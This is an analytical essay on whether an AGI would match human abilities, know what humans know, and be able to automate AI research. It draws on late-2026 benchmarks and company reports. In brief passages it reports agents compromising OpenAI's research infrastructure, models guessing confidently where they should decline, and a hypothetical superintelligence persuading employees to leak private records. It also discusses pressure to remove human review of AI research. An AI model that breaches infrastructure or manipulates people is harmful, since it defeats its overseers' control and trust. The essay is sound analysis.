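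For example, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a small program for practising chess, with three puzzles in which the player can give checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but most often filled the program with impossible positions. When the researchers gave one model repeated feedback, it kept making up positions itself, although the program already included a chess library that could have checked them. Newer models may well do this properly, as the researchers expected.

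They also compared how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Suppose people, an AI system with the curve typical of models since GPT-4, and a system that makes errors at a constant rate all succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes. On 16-hour tasks, their curves imply success rates of about 20 per cent for people, 3 per cent for the AI system and 0.06 per cent for the constant-error system. Since GPT-4, the length of task that models finish half the time has grown from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the shape of their curve has not changed.

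Mineault and colleagues take this as a sign that people recover from errors in a way that models don't. A simpler explanation may be that some people in the sample can do almost any of the tasks and others give up early. The group's success rate would then fall slowly with task length even if nobody ever corrected a mistake.

Memory is the cause that has been tested most directly. When OpenAI and ARC Prize kept the model the same on ARC-AGI-3 but changed what the harness preserved, the scores rose steeply. This tested memory within one game, and there is no comparable test for lasting memory or metacognition. Mineault and colleagues propose training models on recordings of people's eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity, starting with about 500 hours, but say it is an open question whether this would work.

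These causes probably overlap. A skill that isn't recorded in text is also hard to grade, and developers put less effort into skills they can't grade.

### How far ahead the first abilities get

When a system passes people on one ability at a time, it has usually had years to pull ahead on the first by the time it passes them on the last. Gans's example can illustrate this if human level means an expected squared error of at most 0.6 at every point. The system's worst error starts at 0.5 in the short gaps, which meets this standard, and 2 in the long ones. Doubling the number of known points twice lowers the worst error in the long gaps to 0.5, so the system passes people there too. Its worst error in the short gaps is then 0.125, about a fifth of the limit.

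The Policy Lab's dates give a rough idea of the delay. AI models had surpassed all the human groups on scientific knowledge by 2023, and they are forecast to pass the top performers at fluid reasoning in mid-2028, five years later. Astra's results suggest that this may happen sooner, but even if it happened in 2027, the delay would be four years.

Abilities can also improve at very different rates between two models from the same company. From Sol to Astra, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness. OpenAI reports that the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, rose from 65.7 to 72.6 per cent.

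The early leads won't always be large. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, limit how well anyone can do. Developers may also stop working on an ability once it is good enough to sell, and training on something else can even reduce it. But a system that has only just matched people in its weakest ability should be far ahead of them in its strongest ones, provided those abilities have much room to improve and customers still pay for improvement.

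### The case that the gaps are closing

In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still described its puzzles as hard for AI systems and easy for people. This was one of the best-known gaps between people and AI systems, but it lasted less than a year. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on the newer ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. By July the best score was 30.2 per cent with the official harness, and by 3 September it was 62.7 per cent, or 99.9 per cent with preserved reasoning.

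The kinds of failure have changed. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's first description of "Jagged AGI", from April 2025, as superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to find out where it worked. By November 2026, Mollick thought the jaggedness no longer consisted of simple errors or invented facts, which made it harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, found the newer tests a convincing demonstration of what AI can do, though he couldn't afford to repeat them. He quotes Mollick wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long this phase will last.

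AI systems also show signs of the faculties that Mineault and colleagues consider missing. *The Overhang*, published on One Useful Thing in September 2026, describes how Mollick had Fable 5.1 reconstruct Umberto Eco's library in 3D from videos, photographs and two catalogues. It placed about 5,000 books among 27,000 shelf slots, marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown, and drew fog over the bookcases that the cameras never showed. Marking what it didn't know is at least a simple form of metacognition.

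theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that developers can remove any gap that remains. A company can pay enough people to record themselves doing the task and include the recordings in the next round of training. He has yet to hear a reason why AI couldn't learn any given thing that people do, including managing other AI systems.

The record supports him on tasks that have benchmarks. It is less clear on other tasks, partly because gaps without a benchmark attract less work and it would be harder to tell whether they had closed. Recordings also capture only what people do. A video of an editor cutting 182 pages to 30 shows which paragraphs were cut, but not why the editor found them dull. A large number of recordings might still be enough, since models learned grammar from text that rarely explains it. But each gap would need its own recordings and training, so under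 this plan the gaps would still close one at a time.

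## Whether an AGI would know everything humans know

An AI system could match humans in every cognitive ability and still know less than they do about many things, because being able to learn something is different from already knowing it. The premise that an AGI knows what humans know therefore needs its own support.

AIXI, the ideal learner, starts out knowing nothing about Earth. It would learn quickly, but even a perfect learner needs evidence. If someone picks a four-digit code for a bicycle lock at random, no amount of reasoning will reveal which of the 10,000 codes it is. A learner that could ask the owner yes-or-no questions would need up to 14, because 13 answers can distinguish only 2¹³, or 8,192, codes.

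A system can also store a great deal of knowledge and still be poor at learning. An encyclopaedia holds far more facts than any of its readers but cannot learn new ones. Language models are much better at learning than an encyclopaedia, but Genewein and colleagues write that current systems have memorised large parts of the internet and still have clear limitations in continual learning, the ability to take in new knowledge and skills after training.

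GPT-6 Astra was very good at new games, but that skill could not give it the facts it lacked. With its reasoning preserved, it did almost perfectly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but in the same month it answered only 63 per cent of the questions correctly on a test of expert facts, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

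Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the number of facts a model can recall is closely related to its size. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model from 2024, was more reliable on facts than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer model with more general ability. A developer could therefore build a system that learns and reasons well but holds few facts, and let it look up the rest.

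### Four kinds of access

Some human knowledge is published, and some is recorded but private. Some is tacit, meaning the people who have it can't fully put it into words. The rest is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing.

Published knowledge is the easiest kind to get, because developers can include it in the training text or a harness can let the model search for it. But training text has a cutoff date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with knowledge up to April, so a paper published in May was public by then but missing from the training text. A search can fill this gap if the model detects it. Some other published works exist only on paper or behind a paywall. Published sources also contradict each other, so a system that had read all of them would still have to work out which claims are true.

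Whether an AGI would know what is in private records depends more on permission than on ability. Suppose a drug company abandons a compound because it damaged the livers of rats, and never publishes the results. A model trained on public text might recommend the same compound to another company, however good it is at pharmacology. It would need the first company's records, which that company has good reason to keep private. A model that gets such records can make good use of them. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's rating was about 90 points above its predecessor's on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of source files. A very capable system might also steal the records or persuade an employee to share them, but it would have to do this separately for each archive.

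The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in 1966 by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and at a given lean, the radius of the curve has to grow with the square of the speed. At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 117 metres at 10 metres per second. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

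A machine could acquire such skills by practising, as people do. In a test that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2026, language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then has to perform the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Polanyi's argument implies that this should be very hard, because the model has to put everything it learned into writing. But code can specify things that a cyclist can't put into words, such as exactly how far to turn the handlebars at each speed. So a skill that is tacit in people doesn't have to be tacit in a machine. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a related test with real robot arms, and that the best models could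 already do most of the basic tasks.

Watching experts is a less reliable way to learn than practice. A baker adds water because the dough feels stiff, but a video shows only the water going in. A system that learned from the video might conclude that bakers add water at random, or after a certain number of minutes. Genewein and colleagues note more generally that observing someone else's actions can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. To learn the real reason for adding water, the system would need a sensor in the dough or flour to experiment with.

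In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek called the remaining kind knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail empty or half full. The shipper has to know which ships have room this week, and that information will be worthless next week. If, every week, 5 per cent of the facts still correct in a list of this kind go out of date, only about 7 per cent of the list will be right after a year (0.95⁵²).

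An AI system could keep up by constantly collecting reports from sensors, phones and the people who use it. It could also read prices, which Hayek thought already conveyed much of this information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, usually without knowing what caused the shortage. But some people would refuse to help, including the shipper, whose income depends on knowing what others don't. Some of the knowledge also doesn't exist until somebody needs it. A manufacturer may not know how to manage with less tin until the price rises and its engineers look for a substitute.

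### What digital memory makes possible

The best argument for the knowledge premise is that language models' training data already includes much of the written record, and that digital systems can share what they learn in ways people can't. Genewein and colleagues point out that a language model can take in several books in seconds, and that a computer can copy an AI system's memory exactly, along with its code. If one copy spends a month learning Danish tax law, the next thousand copies can start with that knowledge.

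Copies can also pool what they learn while they work. A company that runs 1,000 copies for eight hours collects 8,000 hours of experience, about four years of full-time work. The copies can replay one another's records. If they are nearly identical, they can also share the learning itself. Each copy calculates how its adjustable numbers should change based on its own experience, and all of them then apply the average change. People can share what they learn only by talking, writing or demonstrating.

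Pooling helps less when the copies keep learning the same thing. If 1,000 copies estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the typical error by a factor of only √1,000, or about 32. And if no copy has learned a particular fact, such as which ship has room this week, copying won't supply it.

These advantages depend on how developers build and run a system, not on whether it is general. Anyone can copy a spreadsheet perfectly, although it has no general ability. An AGI might run on analogue hardware, which Genewein and colleagues say could in principle use less energy. Its memories might then be nearly as hard to copy as those in a brain. Even a digital AGI would not share what it learned if its harness deleted each conversation. A hospital and a law firm might use copies of the same model and forbid them to pass on anything from their files.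 Together, the copies would then have seen far more than any one of them knew.

### What models do when they lack a fact

Language models should know the published record better than any other part of human knowledge. The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests how much of it they can recall and how they respond when they can't recall an answer. Its questions come from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues made them hard enough that only an expert in the field should know the answer. The models have no tools and are instructed to decline when they are not confident.

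One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A second AI model grades the replies. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the two main measures are:

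accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, 4 partly right and 12 wrong, and declines the other 24. Its hallucination rate is 12/40, or 30 per cent, although it answered only 12 per cent of all the questions wrongly.

The current version, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with the November results for GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

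| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | above 65% | 59% | below 21% |

Opus 5.5's accuracy can be calculated from its hallucination rate and its overall score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so it must have been more accurate than Opus 5.5.

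Argon could answer the fewest of these questions but almost never made an answer up. GPT-6.2 Astra could answer many more, but it also gave about ten times as many wrong answers. Knowing facts and recognising gaps in that knowledge are therefore separate abilities, and developers can improve either. On the earlier version of the test, the hallucination rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on that version, 1 per cent, belonged to a small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

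The rates also depend on which questions are asked. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Argon's rate was 15 per cent on the earlier version and 4 per cent on the current one, but GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed.

One likely reason models guess so often is that most benchmarks count only correct answers. A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. AA-Omniscience's overall score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.6 points on average (0.2 − 0.8), and guessing raises the score only if the chance of being right is above 50 per cent.

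Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68 per cent. No person is an expert on all 42 of the benchmark's topics, so the best models probably know more of the answers than anyone alive. But humanity combined knows all the answers, since people wrote the sources, and by that standard even Fable 5.1 lacked about a third. A search tool would supply many of the missing facts, but a model that guesses with confidence has no reason to use it. Jackson and colleagues add that searching well requires some prior knowledge, such as what an acronym means in a particular field.

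### Combining knowledge from many fields

A system can benefit from knowing a lot about many subjects without knowing everything. The 42 topics in AA-Omniscience form 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three, and a human expert usually knows one or two topics well. If some discoveries require a fact from each of two distant fields, a system that knows both fields could make some that specialists in either would miss.

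People have found useful ideas by combining published findings. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. The two sets of papers didn't cite each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

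By 2026, AI systems were doing similar searches on a much larger scale. Genewein and colleagues list tournaments in which teams of AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and compare their hypotheses. They also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which connects the limits of quantum computers to a question about polynomials. Leading models can also work across enough fields for such searches. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks from fields as different as biology, earth science and engineering. No human scientist is trained in all of these fields.

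But these successes don't yet show that AI has found connections that specialists had overlooked. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already linked quantum computing to polynomials when they posed their conjecture. Experts wrote the 70 research tasks and the tests for checking the results, so the tasks measure whether a model can do known kinds of research. A new use for a drug is a real discovery only if the drug works, and Swanson's idea also needed a trial.

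Systems can also fail to use a fact that is available to them. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside Astra, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Claude Fable 5.2 made a similar omission with Auden's remarks in Mollick's test. Such lapses are more likely to prevent a discovery that depends on several facts. If a system has a 66 per cent chance of recalling each relevant fact, and the chances are independent, it will recall both of two facts 44 per cent of the time and all of three only 29 per cent of the time.

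An AGI that remembered every published finding would still have to choose which ones to combine. A million findings form about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of them are useless. Suppose one pair in a billion, or 500 in total, would lead to a discovery. A system that recognised all 500, but also mistook one useless pair in a million for a promising one, would produce about 500,000 false leads. Someone would have to test about a thousand ideas for each one that worked. Computers can do much of this checking in mathematics, so AI systems may benefit from their breadth there sooner than in medicine, where each test may take months and need patients.

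### Why a superintelligence would not be omniscient

Yampolskiy uses "omniscience" to mean expert-level knowledge in every field of science, which is much less than the word usually means. A system could have that knowledge, along with everything else people know, and still not know what nobody has discovered. Genewein and colleagues expect AI to go well beyond human intelligence, but they write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list several kinds of limits.

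One limit on what an AGI could know is measurement. Every instrument has finite precision, and in some systems small errors grow quickly. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A better theory of the atmosphere would not remove this limit, because the missing information is about the current state of the air.

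Time also limits what an AGI could know. Finding out whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 70 takes 20 years, unless the system can simulate the body accurately enough or find an earlier sign that predicts the result. Information also can't travel faster than light. Signals from Mars take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth, so no system on Earth can know what has happened there in the past minute.

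Physics also limits how much anyone can compute. A file encrypted with a random 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Trying every key on a computer that erased one bit per key would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 10²² years. A superintelligence might find a flaw in the encryption or persuade the owner to hand over the key, but it could not succeed by trying every key on such a machine.

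Some questions have no general method of solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. One could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts it will stop, and stops if H predicts it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist, however intelligent its designer is.

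These limits are less restrictive in practice than they sound. We can easily tell whether many particular programs will stop, and good approximate answers exist for many problems that would take far too long to solve exactly. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that the limits don't easily settle whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

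## Whether an AGI could do AI engineering

A system that had read everything published about AI might still be unable to build a better system, because AI engineers also rely on skills and records that their employers keep private, and on large numbers of chips. Good's inference that a machine which outdoes people can design better machines therefore depends on which people it outdoes and what information and hardware it has.

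### Good's inference under each standard

If a machine beats every person at every intellectual activity, the inference holds by definition. But Good compared his machine with individuals, and the companies that build today's leading AI systems employ thousands of researchers. A machine could be better than each researcher at that researcher's own job and still get less done than all of them working at once.

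Running many copies would solve this problem if each copy needed little enough computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became expert at AI research and needed about as much computing power to run as current ones, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Good's conclusion also holds for a superintelligence that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts, provided it outperforms them at AI engineering.

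A system at the level of a typical adult would not necessarily be able to do AI engineering. Most adults have never trained a neural network and wouldn't know how to begin. A system that matched the median adult on most cognitive tasks could be just as unable to do it, and running a million copies would not help much, just as a million people who don't know calculus couldn't do it by working together. By contrast, a "Competent AGI" on the scale from Morris and colleagues would be at least as good at AI engineering as the median AI engineer, unless this were one of the tasks on which the definition lets it fall short.

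A system that can learn any human skill could learn AI engineering only if it had enough time, data and access. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so if good judgement about them came from seeing 40 through, one after another, it would take ten years to acquire. A machine with complete records of 40 past runs might learn the same lessons in days. But the companies that carried out those runs keep the records, so developers elsewhere would have to pay for their own runs.

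### The parts of AI engineering

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. All of this work also requires chips and compute, which is the usual word for computing power. The parts differ in how much an outsider could learn by reading:

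| Part | What anyone can read | What an outsider lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Papers on model designs and training methods | Which ideas worked at full scale, and which failed |
| Code | Open-source software for training and running models | Each company's own code |
| Running experiments | General methods | Internal tools, and experience of fixing very large runs |
| Judging results | Statistics and public benchmarks | Private tests, and a sense of which small results will hold up at scale |
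| Data | Web text and ways of filtering it | Purchased expert work, user records and private training exercises |
| Chips | Physics and the principles of chip design | Manufacturing methods that a few firms keep secret |
| Compute | Prices and specifications | The machines themselves, the electricity and someone's permission |

Private know-how seems to be very valuable. Anthropic let the evaluators see internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that revealing the causes of the company's progress risked "handing out a roadmap for others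 to go faster".

If he is right, an AGI trained only on public text would lack some of the most useful knowledge in the field. It could rediscover that knowledge by experiment, as rival companies do, but this would take time and compute. AI systems that already work inside these companies can learn it much more easily, because they write the private code and read the private results. A system's knowledge of AI engineering may therefore depend more on who runs it than on how general it is.

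Chips are harder to improve from inside an AI company. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and the two firms' engineers hold much of the know-how. However, an AI system could do without this knowledge for a while. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use better software in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore focus on whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion.

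Compute is a resource, not a skill, and no amount of ability completely replaces it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with all the most brilliant people in the world, but a hundredth of its current compute, would probably make less progress than it does today. The owners of compute can also withhold it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The compute going into reinforcement learning fell sharply, although the models' abilities had not changed.

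### What AI agents can do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) has the most detailed public figures on how much of this work AI can do. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same period.

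Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives average success rates for broader categories: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. A Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a 29 per cent success rate for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

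AI engineering requires several abilities, and a system can be good at some and poor at others. A project that needs several of them will fail more often than any single step. If an agent had to launch a run, monitor it and analyse the results, and its chances at each step were independent, it would complete all three only 16 per cent of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58). According to OpenAI's September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months.

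The rise in the success rate since March may overstate how much the agents improved. Researchers may have learned which jobs agents handle well and given them more of those jobs, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. The rise could also understate the improvement if researchers give better agents harder jobs.

People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people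 would stay ahead at generating ideas for much longer.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports a similar division of labour at another developer. Nine of the people who built this mathematics and search model rated how independently AI could do 11 kinds of task, on a scale from 1 to 5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, at which AI works on its own towards goals that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2, at which AI carries out procedures that people specify. These ratings are opinions rather than measurements, but they agree with what OpenAI's researchers say about ideas.

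### Evidence from Anthropic, METR and Google

Anthropic's slightly different measure is the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". Pistillo and colleagues report that this share grew from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude can lead work under high-level human supervision, and Anthropic says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously on any part of the research it measured. People still set the broad direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

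Coding agents have had a smaller effect on the pace of research than on the amount of code produced. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before they had coding agents, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, which Anthropic also thinks is a little high. METR then concluded that in October, Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The three estimates come from different months and methods, but a decline from eight to four to two is consistent with writing code being only part of the work.

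METR thinks the use of AI in research probably caused most of this acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes passages reporting that Anthropic's staff say AI helps mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The cause is still disputed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

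Naam also argues that forecasts based on benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real research. He used OpenAI's and Google's own data to estimate how long a task can be before agents' success rate drops below 80 per cent. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while those extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long.

The failures matter less when they are easier to detect. If an agent has a 46 per cent chance of completing a task and makes four independent attempts, at least one will succeed about 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.54⁴). A company could therefore get a lot of good work from an unreliable agent when a test can show which attempt worked. Real attempts are not fully independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

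For open-ended research, there is often no such test. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something new. They stopped with hours left and less than half of one of their budgets spent.

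Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. There is also evidence that machines can exercise research judgement. Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems were better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work, and one in which they produced better solutions to an AI safety problem. The agents in the two case studies lacked the ability to keep using good judgement for six days without anyone to correct them. OpenAI says it has already built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

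### Automating AI research without general intelligence

Generality may not guarantee skill at AI engineering, and it may not be necessary for it either. The engineer Eric Drexler argued the second point in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He suggested thinking of advanced AI as a set of services, each of which performs a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might translate a document, while others propose a design for a neural network, test the design, or assemble its training data.

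AI research consists largely of tasks like these, so developers could automate it one service at a time. The services would improve the tools for building later services, and progress could accelerate even though no single system redesigned itself. None of the services would need unrelated abilities, such as understanding poetry or calming an angry customer. Drexler expected that the collection as a whole could eventually do any task, because it would include a service for developing new services.

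One objection to Drexler is that a single broadly trained system may be better than many narrow ones, because what it learns from one task helps with others. The objection looks fairly strong in 2026. The agents that do research at OpenAI and Anthropic run on general-purpose language models, which can also write essays and plan holidays. But companies use these agents much as Drexler described, with people giving them limited tasks, checking the results and combining those results.

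More specialised systems contribute too. Genewein and colleagues mention work in which AI evolved faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and better circuits for production chips. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so both results can make AI cheaper to run. The method only works on problems for which a program can score each proposed solution, so a company could not use it to decide what to study next.

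AI research requires far fewer abilities than humans have, so a system could do all of it while still being far from matching humans at everything. How far depends on how much of AI research calls for judgement that no program can score. Choosing an experiment and recognising a dull result take a kind of taste that Claude Fable 5.2 lacked when it wrote a 182-page paper for Mollick. If most of the remaining work requires such taste, a system that could automate AI research completely would have to be fairly general.

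### How the slowest work limits the rest

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The 80 days shrink to 0.8, so the project now takes 20.8 days and goes about 4.8 times faster (100/20.8). The general formula, known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

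Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. The unchanged work used to take a fifth of the time and now takes 96 per cent of it. Even if AI did the 80 days' work instantly, the whole project would go only five times faster. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its own researchers' effort too.

By the same formula, companies have a strong reason to automate the remaining work. If AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work by a factor of 100, the project goes 9.2 times as fast, and at 99 per cent it goes 50 times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to pressure companies to let AI review work and make decisions as well. They cite Anthropic's figure that Claude spends around 80 per cent of its session time waiting for a person to respond. A faster model could make such a session at most 1.25 times as fast, while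 removing the waiting would make it five times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays the same size, but it may shrink or grow. A company with cheap AI labour could run thousands of small tests before each expensive training run, and so need fewer of those runs. But cheap labour also produces more work for people to check, and every result that needs a human decision adds to the slow part. In October 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour.

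### Thorstad's objections to runaway growth

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Going five or even fifty times faster is not enough, because the pace could rise once and then stay there. Thorstad argues that the claim that growth will keep accelerating is extraordinary, and that its defenders have not supplied evidence to match.

He gives several reasons to doubt it. Good ideas become harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. A single slow stage can hold up a process even after every other stage has become fast. Computers also need energy and materials, and physics limits how small their parts can be. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance,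 as it did in chess.

Chan and colleagues reply to the point about ideas with r, the returns to research effort, which determines whether an automated research workforce would grow faster than ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient also provides twice as much research labour. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as much labour is available to do it, so the time it takes is multiplied by 2^(1/r)/2.

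If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9.5 and 7.6. If r is 0.7, the first three doublings take 12, 16 and 22 months, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They say that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

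If r stayed at 1.5 after a first doubling of 12 months, the model would give infinitely many doublings in less than five years, which is physically impossible. So r can't stay that high, and Thorstad is right that such growth can't be sustained. But six doublings would already make the software 64 times as efficient, so the practical effect depends on how early the growth slows.

Genewein and colleagues likewise call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption. They expect friction to turn it into an S-curve, though they say nobody knows at what point. They estimate that effective compute, which counts better software as extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, investment a factor of 2.5 and more efficient algorithms a factor of 3. Research by software agents directly affects only the algorithms. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress,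 the factor of 3 would become 9, and effective compute would grow tenfold in about eight months instead of eleven.

They also discuss obstacles that could slow this down. More advanced systems may need much more compute to run, which would offset efficiency gains. High-quality training data may run out, although systems might replace it with data from their own practice. Tasks that still require people would become bottlenecks, and laws and regulations may restrict what companies can do.

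Compute for experiments may be the most important of these uncertainties. According to Chan and colleagues, if the compute needed to test an idea grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Even millions of automated researchers would have to wait for the same machines. If small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale, the researchers could test far more ideas on the machines they have. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

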